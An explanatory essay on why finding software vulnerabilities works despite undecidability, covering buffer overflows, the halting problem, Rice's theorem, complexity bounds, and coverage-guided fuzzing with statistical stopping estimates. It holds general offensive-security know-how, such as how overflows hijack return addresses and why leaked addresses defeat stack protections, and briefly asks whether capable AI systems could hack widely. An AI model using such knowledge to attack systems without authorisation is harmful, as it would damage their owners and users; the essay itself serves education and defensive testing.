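# Finding software vulnerabilities when program analysis is undecidable

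## What is a software vulnerability, and why might theory make one hard to find?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program or its configuration that lets someone violate the system's security policy. An intruder who finds one may be able to read other people's mail or take over the whole machine. Security researchers and criminals both look for vulnerabilities by reading code, running programs that test other programs and, more recently, using AI models to analyze the code. But computer scientists have known since 1936 that no general procedure can answer certain questions about what a program will do, and whether a program contains a vulnerability looks very much like one of those questions.

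The definition depends on the term *security policy*. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines this as a set of rules or principles that direct how a system protects its sensitive and critical resources. "Only the account holder may read this mailbox" is such a rule. These rules are often unwritten, and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of reported flaws, includes violations of both implicit and explicit policies in its definition of a vulnerability (*Vulnerability*).

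Whether something is a vulnerability can therefore depend on who runs the system and for what purpose. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) gives the example of a DNS server, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. If the server answers queries from anyone on the internet, that breaks the policy if its operator meant it for one office, but not if the operator meant it as a public service.

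### A program with a flaw in it

The short program below is written in a simplified version of the language C. It does the same job as an example in *CWE-120*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of the kinds of weakness that turn into vulnerabilities. The program prompts the user for a last name and copies the answer, one character at a time, into an array (a row of numbered slots in memory) with room for 20 characters.

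```
void ask_name() {
    char last_name[20];          // slots 0 to 19
    int i = 0;

    print("Enter your last name: ");
    char c = read_character();
    while (c != NEWLINE) {
        last_name[i] = c;        // store the character in slot i
        i = i + 1;
        c = read_character();
    }
}
```

The program works for the name "Garcia", whose six characters go into the first six slots. In MITRE's example, the input "Very_very_long_last_name" breaks it. That name has 24 characters, and the first 20 fill the array. Neither the loop nor C itself compares `i` with 20, so the program writes the last four characters into the memory just past the array's end, an error called a *buffer overflow*.

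An array like this one normally sits on the *stack*, a region of memory where a running program keeps temporary data and bookkeeping information. CVE Find's *CWE-121 Detail* describes the most prominent piece of that bookkeeping, the stored return address, which is the place in memory where the computer should continue once the current function has finished. An input that runs far enough past the end of the array can overwrite this address, and the computer then continues from wherever the new value points.

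Four stray characters may well land in unused space and do no noticeable harm. A longer run of nonsense will probably send the computer to a meaningless address and crash the program. But an attacker can choose the characters, so that what the programmer thought of as a name determines which instructions the machine carries out next. MITRE lists both crashes and the running of unauthorised code as outcomes, and adds that an attacker who can run code can often defeat any other protection the system has.

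This matters mainly when the input comes from a stranger, since the computer's owner can already run any code on it. In another of MITRE's examples, a server accepts a connection and copies the connecting machine's host name into a fixed-size array, again without checking the length. Someone far from the server may control that name.

(Modern systems make the attacker's job harder than this sketch suggests. Some compilers place a check value on the stack and stop the program if it has changed, and operating systems shuffle the positions of code and data in memory so that the attacker doesn't know which address to aim for. MITRE rates these measures as useful but incomplete, partly because attackers often have a second flaw that discloses the addresses.)

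In the same program, the *bug* is the missing comparison. Bojanova (2023), in *Bug, Fault, Error, Weakness, or Vulnerability*, a poster from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a security bug as a defect in code or in a specification, and a software vulnerability as a chain that starts with a bug, passes through the errors it causes, and ends in behaviour that an attacker can use. Here the missing comparison lets `i` grow beyond 19, and the program then writes outside the array. Most bugs don't start such a chain. For example, a misspelling in the prompt "Enter your last name" is a bug, but an attacker can't use it. The DNS server may have no defect in its code at all, so CERT/CC's wider definition is needed to cover configuration mistakes.

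An *exploit* is an input or a program that uses a vulnerability to cause the violation. The trade association BSA defines it similarly, as software or sample code that uses a vulnerability to cause unintended behaviour. The 24-character name shows that the bug exists, but it is an exploit only if it violates the system's policy, for example by crashing a service that was supposed to stay up. An input that makes the machine run the attacker's own instructions takes far more care to build.

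A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw. NIST also records the phrase "repair job". This program needs only one extra condition, so that the loop also stops when `i` reaches 20. A patch protects only the machines on which it has been installed. Spring distinguishes the vulnerability in a product from its instances, one in every installed copy, and a widely used program can have millions of copies.

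A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the people responsible for the software have not fixed because they do not yet know of it. Google uses a narrower definition, counting only vulnerabilities that attackers used before a patch was public, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). By that definition, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. These counts necessarily exclude zero-days that nobody has used and those that someone has used without anyone noticing.

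### Two things no algorithm can do

A reader who has seen the missing comparison once can spot it in any program this short. But two theorems rule out an automated checker that can take any program and report, correctly and in finite time, whether it can ever misbehave.

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the *halting problem*, which is to determine correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop when started on that input. An algorithm here means a fixed procedure that always finishes and gives an answer. Running the program settles the question only if it stops. If it is still running after a year, it may stop the next day or never.

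Goldbach's conjecture shows why a general method would be astonishing. The conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers (10 is 3 + 7, for instance). A programmer can write, in a dozen lines, a program that tries 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops at the first even number that is not such a sum. The program stops exactly when the conjecture is false, so a halting checker would settle the conjecture, along with a great many other problems in mathematics, without any mathematical insight into them. If the flawed copying loop came after this search, the overflow could happen only if the conjecture were false, so a perfect bug checker would also have to settle it.

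Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result in the early 1950s. *Rice's theorem* is the statement that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable. "What a program computes" means which output, if any, it gives for each input. "Non-trivial" means only that some programs have the property and others lack it. The tutorial *Rice's Theorem* lists some questions that fall under the theorem:

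- Does this program ever output the word "hello"?
- Does it sort lists correctly?
- Does it always give the same results as this other program?

No algorithm answers any of these questions correctly for all programs. A machine can easily answer questions about a program's text, however, such as whether it has more than 100 lines.

The tutorial concludes that no tool can guarantee to find every vulnerability in arbitrary code. Writing past the end of an array is not strictly an output, so applying the theorem to memory errors takes a short extra step. Spring makes the same point about current practice, where some seventy years of work on proving things about programs have produced many tools that are good at particular properties in particular kinds of system, but no general-purpose method.

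### "Impossible" and "too slow"

People often confuse undecidability with intractability. A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* when no algorithm answers it correctly for every input, no matter how fast the computer is or how long it runs. A problem is *intractable*, as the term is used here, when algorithms for it exist but every known one takes far too long on large inputs.

The standard example of the second kind is *satisfiability*. Take a formula built from variables that can each be true or false, such as

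(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

and ask whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. For this one the answer is yes: let a and c be true and b false. There is certainly an algorithm, since one can try every combination. But each extra variable doubles the number of combinations. Twenty variables give about a million. Three hundred give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a machine that tried a billion billion combinations a second would need around 10⁷² seconds to get through them, when the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

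Some methods are cleverer than trying everything, but nobody has found one that is fast on all formulas, and there is reason to doubt that one exists, because satisfiability is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which someone given the right evidence can quickly check a "yes" answer. For satisfiability, the evidence is the list of values. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A problem is NP-hard if a quick algorithm for it would yield a quick algorithm for every problem in NP, including thousands in scheduling, routing and circuit design that people have tried hard to solve. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but no one has proved it.

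Both labels describe the *worst case*. Because satisfiability is NP-hard, most computer scientists believe that every algorithm for it is slow on some formulas. But we can't infer from this how hard the formulas in an engineer's work will be. Programs called SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with a million variables that come from checking chip designs, yet they can fail on a formula with a few hundred variables that someone has built to be difficult.

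Undecidability is also a worst-case notion. For every bug checker, there is some program on which it gives a wrong answer or never answers. The theorems don't establish how often such programs occur among ordinary software such as browsers and mail servers. The flawed program above is not typical of the hard cases, since the first long name exposes its flaw.

For some purposes, a problem's difficulty is useful only if typical cases are hard. A cipher designer, for example, needs key recovery to be hard for practically every key that a user might draw at random. If an attacker can recover all but a few keys in an afternoon, the cipher is insecure, even if those few are extremely hard to recover.

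### The puzzle

People find software vulnerabilities in large numbers, though the theorems alone might suggest that the work would be slow and unreliable. A vulnerability reported through the usual channels receives an entry in a register called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The research organisation Epoch AI used this register to build a dataset, *Cyber vulnerabilities*. It contains 17,004 entries published in October 2026, or roughly 550 a day, compared with 4,235 in October 2025. About half of the October 2026 entries are rated high or critical in severity.

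These figures go by publication date, which may be months after discovery. They also depend on reporting habits. When the developers of the Linux operating system gained the right to issue their own entries in February 2024, they began issuing them for thousands of old bug fixes, which raised the totals without any matching rise in flaws. Epoch AI also notes that a large jump in reports coincided with the April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that its developer Anthropic described as able to find vulnerabilities on its own. But submissions to the register had already risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). NIST used to analyse every entry and add details such as a severity score, but in April 2026 it stopped trying to do so for all of them because it could no longer keep up.

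No method can tell in general whether a program has bugs, yet people and machines find hundreds of vulnerabilities a day. This raises the questions of how they do it and whether the theory limits what a very capable AI system could do by hacking. Writers disagree about the second question. Some think the hardness results limit what any intelligence could break into, however capable. Others reply that an intruder needs only one usable flaw in software that people actually run, and may find it without having to solve a hard problem.

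## What does undecidability forbid, and what does it leave possible?

A perfect overflow checker would read any program's text and always finish. It would report "unsafe" if some input makes the program write outside one of its arrays, as the long last name did, and "safe" otherwise. Nobody can build such a checker. The proof is short, and its details matter because it rules out much less than people often suppose.

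### From halting to overflows

The proof builds on Turing's result about halting, which has a short proof of its own. Suppose someone had written a function `halts(p, x)` that always returns the right answer, true or false, to whether program `p` stops on input `x`. A program's text is itself data, so a program can receive its own text as input. Now consider this one:

```
void contrary(program p) {
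    if (halts(p, p)) {
        while (true) { }     // loop forever
    }
}
```

Suppose we run `contrary` on its own text. If `halts` returns true, meaning that `contrary` will stop, `contrary` loops forever. If `halts` returns false, `contrary` stops at once. The answer is wrong either way, so no such function exists.

Machiry, in *Undecidability of Program Properties*, carries this result over to arrays by *reduction*, which means showing that anyone who could solve the new problem could also solve the old one. Take any machine M and any input x, and write the following program (slightly adapted from Machiry's):

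```
void main() {
    char a[1];           // a single slot, number 0
    simulate(M, x);      // carry out M's steps, one by one
    a[2] = 'A';          // there is no slot 2
}
```

The last line runs only if the simulation ends, which happens only if M halts on x. Machiry's version calls M directly, which works only if M has no overflow of its own. A simulator that stays within its own arrays, whatever M does, leaves the last line as the only possible source of an overflow. A perfect checker would therefore report `main` as unsafe exactly when M halts on x. Since `main` can be written mechanically for any M and x, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

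This argument doesn't depend on how the checker works, so it also applies to a checker built around an AI model, as long as the whole checker is a program running on a computer. The argument isn't specific to arrays either. *The Wabi-Sabi of Static Analysis*, a blog post from GrammaTech, which sells analysis tools, gives a similar proof for null pointers (references to a memory location that doesn't exist). In that proof, a program runs the tool on itself and then does the opposite of what the tool predicted.

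### Rice's theorem in full

It would be convenient to skip the reduction and cite Rice's theorem, but the theorem doesn't quite cover overflows. To see why, one needs the exact statement. Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write φₑ for the function that program e computes. So φₑ(x) is the program's output on input x, and it is undefined if the program never stops on x. Let C be a set of such functions that contains at least one of them but not all. Then

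**the set { e : φₑ ∈ C } is undecidable.**

This is the theorem stated earlier, with C standing for the non-trivial property. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) worked with the sets of numbers that programs can list, whereas textbooks now usually use functions. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) contains a proof that the proof-assistant software Rocq has checked line by line.

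The usual proof is similar to the one for arrays. Suppose the function that is undefined everywhere is not in C (if it is, swap C for its complement). Pick a program g whose function is in C. For any M and x, build a new program that, given an input y, simulates M on x and then runs g on y. If M halts on x, the new program computes the same function as g, which is in C. If M doesn't halt, the new program never produces output, so its function is undefined everywhere and not in C. An algorithm that decides membership in C would therefore solve the halting problem.

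C is a set of functions, so any two programs that give the same outputs must get the same verdict. But two such programs can differ in whether they have an overflow. If a programmer added a line to a correct program that writes one character into unused memory beyond an array, the outputs might well stay the same, yet the program would now have an overflow. Hemaspaandra and Rothe stress this limit in a footnote to *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, using the example of whether a machine runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776. This question is about how the machine runs, and it is easy to decide by running the machine for seven steps.

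Rice's theorem alone doesn't settle whether a question about how a program runs is decidable, so the overflow needs its own reduction. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, have since proved a version of the theorem for a broad class of such questions that meet certain technical conditions.

### A bug has a witness

A single input that causes an overflow is enough to back up the checker's verdict of "unsafe". Anyone can run the program on that input, in an environment that checks every memory access, and see the overflow happen after finitely many steps. Such an input is a *finite witness*. No single run can show that the program is safe, because another input might still cause an overflow.

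This makes the question "does this program have a reachable overflow?" *semi-decidable*, meaning that an algorithm can confirm every yes in finite time but may run forever when the answer is no. The algorithm has to alternate between inputs, because the program might never stop on the first one. In round n, it runs the first n inputs for n steps each. If the 500th input causes an overflow at step 80,000, the search finds it in round 80,000. The search eventually finds every reachable overflow in any program. Rice describes the same technique in the 1953 paper, with all the functions producing their values side by side.

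No algorithm can confirm the absence of a reachable overflow for every program that has none. If one could, a programmer could run it alongside a bug search that finishes whenever a reachable overflow exists. One of the two would always finish, so together they would decide whether any given program has a reachable overflow, which no algorithm can do.

Semi-decidability guarantees that a search can eventually find a flaw if one exists, but not that it will do so quickly. Suppose a search tests the program that asks for a last name by trying every possible line of text, shortest first. The shortest line that overflows the array has 21 characters. With 255 possible values for each character, more than 10⁴⁸ shorter lines come before it. At a billion billion lines a second, the search would need over 10³⁰ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. Someone who holds down a key for a few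 seconds would find the same flaw on the first attempt. The time needed depends heavily on the order in which the search tries inputs, and the theory provides no method for choosing a good order.

For security, the asymmetry between finding a vulnerability and proving there are none matters more than the impossibility itself. An intruder needs only one input that triggers a vulnerability, but a defender who wants certainty must prove that no such input exists, and there is no general method for doing that.

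Some violations have no finite witness. If a server hangs forever on a request, watching it for an hour doesn't show whether it has hung or only slowed down. Machiry gives a program of a few lines that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Every number anyone has tried reaches 1, but nobody has proved that they all do. If some number kept climbing forever, no finite run would reveal it. In practice an operator can avoid this problem by requiring an answer to every request within ten seconds, because any violation of that rule has a finite witness.

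Showing that a program leaks secret information may take two runs. Suppose a program answers a stranger's query with 7. That run alone doesn't show whether the 7 depends on a password stored inside. A tester has to change the password, repeat the query and see whether the answer changes. Two finished runs with different answers are still a finite witness, so a search through pairs of runs would eventually find such a leak.

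### All programs, or this program

Undecidability doesn't put any particular program beyond analysis. Rice added a caveat to the theorem: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." For a single program, safety is trivially decidable, because either an algorithm that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. The hard part is knowing which one is right, which requires an argument about that particular program.

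Such an argument may be very deep or very shallow. Machiry describes a program that reads three whole numbers a, b and c and crashes if a³ + b³ = c³. If the numbers must be positive and the arithmetic is exact, the program never crashes, because no such numbers exist. Proving this took serious mathematics. It is the cubic case of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians settled for cubes in the eighteenth century and for all higher powers only in the 1990s. But the C code in Machiry's notes only checks that the three numbers don't add up to zero, so the input 0, 1, 1 crashes it, and a patient reader can find that input in a minute.

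In *Sub-Turing Islands in the Wild*, Barr, Binkley and colleagues (2019) look for "sub-Turing islands", regions of code where a question is decidable even though it is undecidable for programs in general. Spring cites an analysis of 1,100 Android applications in which 22% of the non-trivial methods (a method is a named block of code) had at least one decidable property. Deciding one property is much less than a full security check, and Spring points out that these methods also exchange data with code outside the islands. The figure still shows that researchers can measure how often exact answers are available.

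### Missed bugs, false alarms or no answer

*Static Program Analysis*, by Møller and Schwartzbach, lists three requirements for a perfect analyser: it misses no errors, raises no false alarms, and always gives an answer. No tool can meet all three for every program, but any two are easy to meet. A tool that flags every program always answers and misses no errors, while one that flags no program always answers and raises no false alarms. The interleaved search misses no errors and raises no false alarms, but it runs forever on a safe program. Designers of real tools partly relax all three requirements, or relax one in a controlled way, and try to keep the tool useful.

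An analysis that misses no violation of the kind it checks is *sound*. (Some texts use the word the other way round. Cash and Ur (2022), in *Software Security Techniques*, call an analysis sound if it raises no false alarms. Kalhauge, in *Introduction*, traces the confusion to logic, where a sound system proves only true things. If the tool's claim is "this program is correct", soundness means missing no bug. If its claim is "here is a bug", soundness means no false alarms.)

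The compiler for the language Java contains a small sound analysis that millions of programmers meet. Java doesn't let a program read a variable before giving it a value. Course notes from Grinnell College (2022) show that checking this exactly is undecidable, and that the compiler therefore approximates. It rejects this fragment, for example:

```
int x;
if (n > 0) { x = 5; }
if (n > 0) { print(x); }
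```

The fragment is harmless because the program prints `x` only when `n` is above zero, and `x` is then 5. But the compiler doesn't connect the two conditions, so it stops with the message that `x` "might not have been initialized". The programmer can fix this false alarm in a few seconds by adding a line. If a tool raises ten thousand false alarms on a large program, checking them may take so long that nobody reads the warning about a real bug.

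A sound checker that always answers must raise false alarms on infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, adding a list of exceptions would make the checker perfect, and no perfect checker exists. Baldan and colleagues prove a stronger result of this kind for the questions their theorem covers. But these programs could all be ones that nobody would ever write. GrammaTech argues, more optimistically, that nothing in the theory limits how accurate a tool can become if it is allowed an occasional error. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but the mathematics supports it.

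Soundness is also difficult for practical reasons. Kalhauge quotes a manifesto's claim that virtually all published whole-program analyses are unsound because they skip awkward features of real programming languages. One can also keep soundness and precision by giving up automation. Oh (2026), in *AAA616*, a lecture course on program analysis, lists automation as the third desirable property, alongside soundness (capturing all of a program's behaviours) and precision (capturing only those). People who prove single programs correct usually give up automation and supply the difficult steps of the proof themselves.

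An attacker has a much easier task. They can tolerate missed bugs because one exploitable bug is enough. False alarms take effort to check, but the attacker can weed them out by running the program on the suspected input, because a real overflow has an input that triggers it. The attacker can also stop a search that takes too long.

### Real computers are finite

Turing's and Rice's theorems, however, concern programs with unlimited memory, as Cash and Ur acknowledge in a disclaimer, and no actual computer has unlimited memory. A machine with N possible states and no new input must, within N steps, either stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. So the halting problem for such a machine is decidable. If the machine takes input, a checker can work out which states can follow each state, record those it reaches, and check whether any involves an overflow. This search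 always ends because the number of states is finite.

The reply is correct but nearly useless as a method. Spring counts the states for a program that may use 3.5 gigabytes of memory, an amount available on a mid-range phone in 2020. Each of the 3.5 billion bytes can hold 256 values, so there are 256 to the power 3.5 billion states, or about 10 to the power 8,428,839,878. Cryptographers regard 10⁷⁷ possibilities as safely beyond any search.

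This number only measures how much work it would take to visit the states one at a time, so it is a weaker reason to think that vulnerabilities never run out than Spring suggests. A program that fills 3.5 gigabytes with whatever a user types, checking the limit as it goes, and then prints it all back has just as many states, but a short argument about its loop covers all of them. Spring allows for such arguments and estimates that if verification reduced each kilobyte of memory to a single true-or-false statement, about 10 to the power 1,028,912 combinations would remain. But this again assumes that someone has to check the combinations one by one.

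Spring also argues that a program connected to a network isn't finite, since it can read and write without limit. This seems only partly right. Unlimited input alone doesn't make analysis undecidable again, because a machine with finite memory still has finitely many states. Analysis becomes undecidable only if the program can also store ever more data on other machines and fetch it back. Some programs can do this, but their overflows may have nothing to do with it.

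### How hard are the bounded questions?

A better way to take finiteness seriously is to ask how the cost of a bounded question grows. Fix a limit on the length of the input and on the number of steps, and ask whether any input within the limit makes the program overflow within that many steps. This question is *NP-complete*, which means that it belongs to NP and is also NP-hard, if its size includes the limits themselves as well as the length of the program. It belongs to NP because the triggering input is quick to check: run the program on it until the step limit. It is NP-hard because a program can contain a satisfiability problem, as this one does with the formula from the previous section:

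```
read a, b, c             // each is true or false
if ((a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c))
    write past the end of an array
```

The overflow is reachable exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. If the formula is a hard one in 300 variables, finding the overflow means solving it. Müller-Olm and Rüthing similarly construct a program in which one variable ends up as 1 on every path exactly when a formula has no solution, so even checking whether a variable is constant can be intractable.

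If we drop the limit on running time but keep the limit on memory, a program with n bits of memory can run through as many as 2ⁿ states, even if its text is only a few lines long. Deciding whether such a compactly described program can ever reach a bad state is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. The class includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe that it also includes harder problems. One source of the extra difficulty is that a program may take an enormous number of steps to reach the bad state. For example, it could count upwards in 300 bits of memory and overflow an array only when the counter reaches its last value, after about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps.

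Yet anyone who reads the program can easily solve that example, because a counter that keeps increasing will reach the end. NP-completeness and PSPACE-completeness, like undecidability, describe only the worst case. The program that asks for a last name is an easy instance of the same NP-complete question.

Programmers can easily create hard instances on purpose. A cryptographic *hash function* scrambles an input into a short value, and nobody knows how to reverse it. A programmer could write code that overflows an array only when the hash of the input equals some stored number. A reviewer would see the dangerous line immediately, but only the person who chose the number would know an input that reaches it. The missing length check in the last-name program is not hidden behind such a condition. Whether the same is true of most flaws in browsers and mail servers is an empirical question, which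 we can answer by looking for them.

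## How does fuzzing find bugs, and when does it stop finding them?

One of the easiest ways to look for flaws is *fuzzing*, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for misbehaviour. The name comes from `fuzz`, a small program by Miller, Fredriksen and So that produces a stream of random characters. Their paper, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), traces the idea to a stormy night when one of them was working from home over a telephone line. The rain put stray characters into the commands, which crashed programs that were assumed to be reliable.

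The three researchers then tested 88 standard programs, such as editors, compilers and mail readers, across seven versions of the UNIX operating system, though they tried only one program on one of the versions. They fed the programs streams of up to about 100,000 random characters. Some streams contained only printable characters, while others also included control characters and zero bytes. A program failed if it crashed or hung, and they did not check whether its output was correct. On the six systems with full tests, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs failed.

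One of the most common causes was the same missing length check as in the last-name program. A stranger bug was in the C shell, which runs users' commands. The shell crashed on a random string because its error-printing routine treated the user's text as formatting instructions. After finding the cause, the researchers wrote a string by hand that specified a field 888,888,888 characters wide, and most versions of the shell hung while printing spaces.

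The method still finds bugs. Three decades after the original experiment, Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021) repeated it with the same technique in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*. Dyninst's code page for the project, which has the same title, lists failures in 9 of 74 programs on Linux (12%), 12 of 76 on macOS (16%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%). The rates in the group's earlier tests were lower, at 9% on Linux and 7% on macOS, according to course material from the University of Wisconsin. Many such failures are not vulnerabilities, because people mostly run these programs on their own files.

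### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

The original `fuzz` generated each input without regard to what earlier inputs had done. Most modern fuzzers are *coverage-guided*, which means that they record which parts of the program each input reaches and build on the inputs that reach something new. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, describe two popular ones, AFL and LibFuzzer. Both work roughly like this:

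1. The tester supplies some *seed* inputs, such as a few small image files for a program that displays images.
2. The fuzzer picks a seed and *mutates* it, for example by changing a byte, deleting a stretch or copying in part of another seed.
3. It runs the program on the result, while extra instructions in the program record which branches the run takes. (A branch is one of the ways the program can go at a decision such as an `if`.)
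4. If the run takes a new branch, or takes a known branch sufficiently more often than before, the fuzzer adds the input to its collection of seeds. Otherwise it throws the input away.
5. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for a human to examine. If not, it returns to step 2.

Counting how often a run takes each branch helps with the last-name program. A three-letter name already takes every branch there, but the overflow happens only after the loop has gone round 21 times. A fuzzer that counts passes will keep longer names and mutate them into still longer ones. (For this program even blind fuzzing is enough, because a stream of random bytes has a 92% chance of containing no line break among its first 21.)

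Looking only for crashes misses many memory errors, because they do no visible harm. Testers therefore usually add a *sanitizer*, instrumentation that stops a program and reports an error when the program does something forbidden, such as reading outside an array. AddressSanitizer, a common sanitizer for memory errors, would stop the last-name program at the 21st character.

A sanitizer detects only violations of the rules built into it. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) gives the example of an attack that raises the attacker's privileges. A fuzzer might generate an input that carries out such an attack and then discard it, because the program neither crashed nor broke a rule that the sanitizer checks. Similarly, the fuzzer would find nothing wrong with the DNS server that answers strangers against its operator's wishes.

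### A four-byte lock

Marcel Böhme, a researcher who works on the statistics of fuzzing, explains the value of feedback in a talk with a program that crashes on one particular four-character input (Böhme (2023) uses the word "bad!"):

```
read s                       // four bytes
if (s[0] == 'b')
    if (s[1] == 'a')
        if (s[2] == 'd')
            if (s[3] == '!')
                crash
```

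Each byte can take 256 values. A fuzzer that picks all four bytes at random on each try has a 1 in 256⁴ chance of triggering the crash, so it needs about 4.3 billion tries on average.

Now suppose that the fuzzer saves any input that takes a new branch, such as the first one that starts with "b", and makes its next changes to that input. To find the "a", it has to change the second byte to the right one of 256 values. It doesn't know which byte to change, so it picks one of the four positions at random. Each step therefore takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries on average, and all four steps take 4,096.

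Böhme's own figure for a simple coverage-guided fuzzer is about 10,000 tries, because the fuzzer also has to choose which saved input to mutate. After the first success it has two saved inputs, and if it picks evenly between them, half its tries go to the old one. The second step therefore takes twice as many tries as the first, the third takes three times as many, and the fourth takes four times as many. The total is 1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10,240. Preferring inputs that reach rarely visited code brings the total back down to about 4,000. On Böhme's machine, 10,000 tries at this tiny program take 150 microseconds, compared with 6.3 seconds for four billion.

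This depends on the program comparing the bytes one at a time. If it compares all four at once, an input with three correct bytes takes the same branch as an input with none, so the fuzzer gets no sign of progress and again needs 4.3 billion tries. Such comparisons are common, partly because many file formats begin with a fixed "magic number" that the program checks first.

Real programs also run much more slowly than this one. At a thousand runs a second, 4.3 billion tries take about 50 days. Guessing an eight-byte constant all at once would take over 500 million years. A fuzzer that could guess the bytes one at a time, always building on its latest success, would need about 16,000 tries, or 16 seconds.

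To restore the missing feedback, a tester can supply a valid file as a seed, which already contains the correct magic number, or have the compiler split the comparison into single bytes. LibFuzzer can also use the values that a program compares, so that a near miss may count as progress. None of these methods gets a fuzzer past the hash condition from the previous section, because changing one byte of the input scrambles the whole hash, so a near miss doesn't bring the fuzzer any closer.

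### Estimating what remains

If a fuzzer has run for a week without finding anything, the program may be free of bugs, or the fuzzer may be stuck. Miller's group said in 1989 that they couldn't estimate how many bugs remained in a given program. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes a way to estimate a related quantity, the probability that the fuzzer will find anything new if it keeps running.

The method comes from ecology. Biologists who trap insects in a rain forest catch the common species many times and miss most of the rare ones, but they can still use the catch to estimate how much they have missed. STADS (Software Testing as Discovery of Species) treats each input as a trapped insect and the program's behaviour on that input, for example the path it takes through the code, as the insect's species. The chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is then approximately

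**f₁ / n,**

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours that exactly one of them has shown. If a million inputs have produced 50 such behaviours, the chance is 50 / 1,000,000 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

To see why this works, suppose we shuffle the million inputs and look at the last one. Its behaviour is new exactly when no other input shares it. That is true of 50 inputs, so the chance that one of them comes last is 50 in a million. The next input the fuzzer generates is in almost the same position as that last one, so its chance of showing new behaviour is about the same.

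If no input has caused an error so far, the same number is a rough upper limit on the chance that the next one will, because an error would itself be a new behaviour. A limit of one in 20,000 isn't very reassuring when the fuzzer tries a thousand inputs a second, since it allows for an error every 20 seconds on average. Böhme imagines a client who wants the chance to be at most one in 100 million.

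Other formulas estimate how long that would take. Suppose 25 behaviours have each occurred exactly twice. Then an estimated 50² / (2 × 25) = 50 behaviours are still unseen, and by the extrapolation formula the fuzzer needs about 8.5 million more inputs to reach the client's target. But this formula treats the 50 unseen behaviours as equally rare. If some are a thousand times rarer than the rest, the fuzzer will need much longer to find them.

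An older objection is that nobody can extrapolate from software tests at all. John Rushby argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, whereas a program may behave correctly on one input and fail on its neighbour. Böhme replies that the estimator doesn't assume continuity. It estimates the chance of finding something new, not what the program will do on any particular untested input. A branch that random inputs take once in 10²⁰ tries adds only 10⁻²⁰ to that chance, so never reaching it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

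This also makes the estimate a poor guide to what an attacker could find. It describes what one fuzzer is likely to find by continuing in the same way, whereas an attacker can read the code, see the rare branch and work out how to reach it instead of drawing inputs at random. A small f₁/n is a good reason to stop this fuzzer, but it doesn't show that the program is safe.

The shuffling argument assumes that the fuzzer draws every input in the same way, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes what it draws whenever it saves a new seed. Suppose it fails a million times to match a file format's magic number and then succeeds. It may now be able to reach thousands of new branches, but the million failures still count in n and make the estimate too low. One could count only the inputs since the last discovery, but that leaves a much smaller sample.

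Böhme tested the estimators on AFL anyway, fuzzing six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The bias was reasonably low and shrank as the inputs accumulated. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, Olivas and colleagues, 2025) describes two later methods that adapt the statistics further. One extends STADS to the risk of stopping a campaign early, and the other estimates how much of the code a fuzzer can reach. The second would help a tester whose fuzzer has stalled at 60% of the branches, since the rest may be unreachable by any input.

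### The cost of the next bug

When a fuzzer stalls, the obvious response is to buy more computers. Böhme and Falk studied how much this helps, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open source programs. They ran LibFuzzer for six hours at a time on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's public fuzzing service, and on 25 benchmark programs with known vulnerabilities. They also ran AFL on six other programs for four days each, and continued with one of these, libxml2, for 90 days.

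The main experiments simulated different numbers of machines by rescaling the clock. If one machine found a bug after eight hours, eight machines were assumed to find it after one hour. This is optimistic because it treats a group of machines as a single faster one, with no time lost in sharing discoveries. In a small experiment with real parallel runs, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share their seeds scaled little better than 32 blind ones.

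More machines find the same bugs proportionally faster. Crashes that took one machine 5 hours and 55 minutes to find took 512 machines less than a minute. The rescaling guarantees this result, so it isn't independent evidence of the speedup. For blind fuzzing, though, the speedup also follows from simple probability.

In the same amount of time, each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities. A straight line fitted to this pattern explained at least 97% of the variation in the benchmark. The number of branches covered usually grew in the same way or more slowly. For Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, 64 machines covered no more branches in 45 minutes than eight did.

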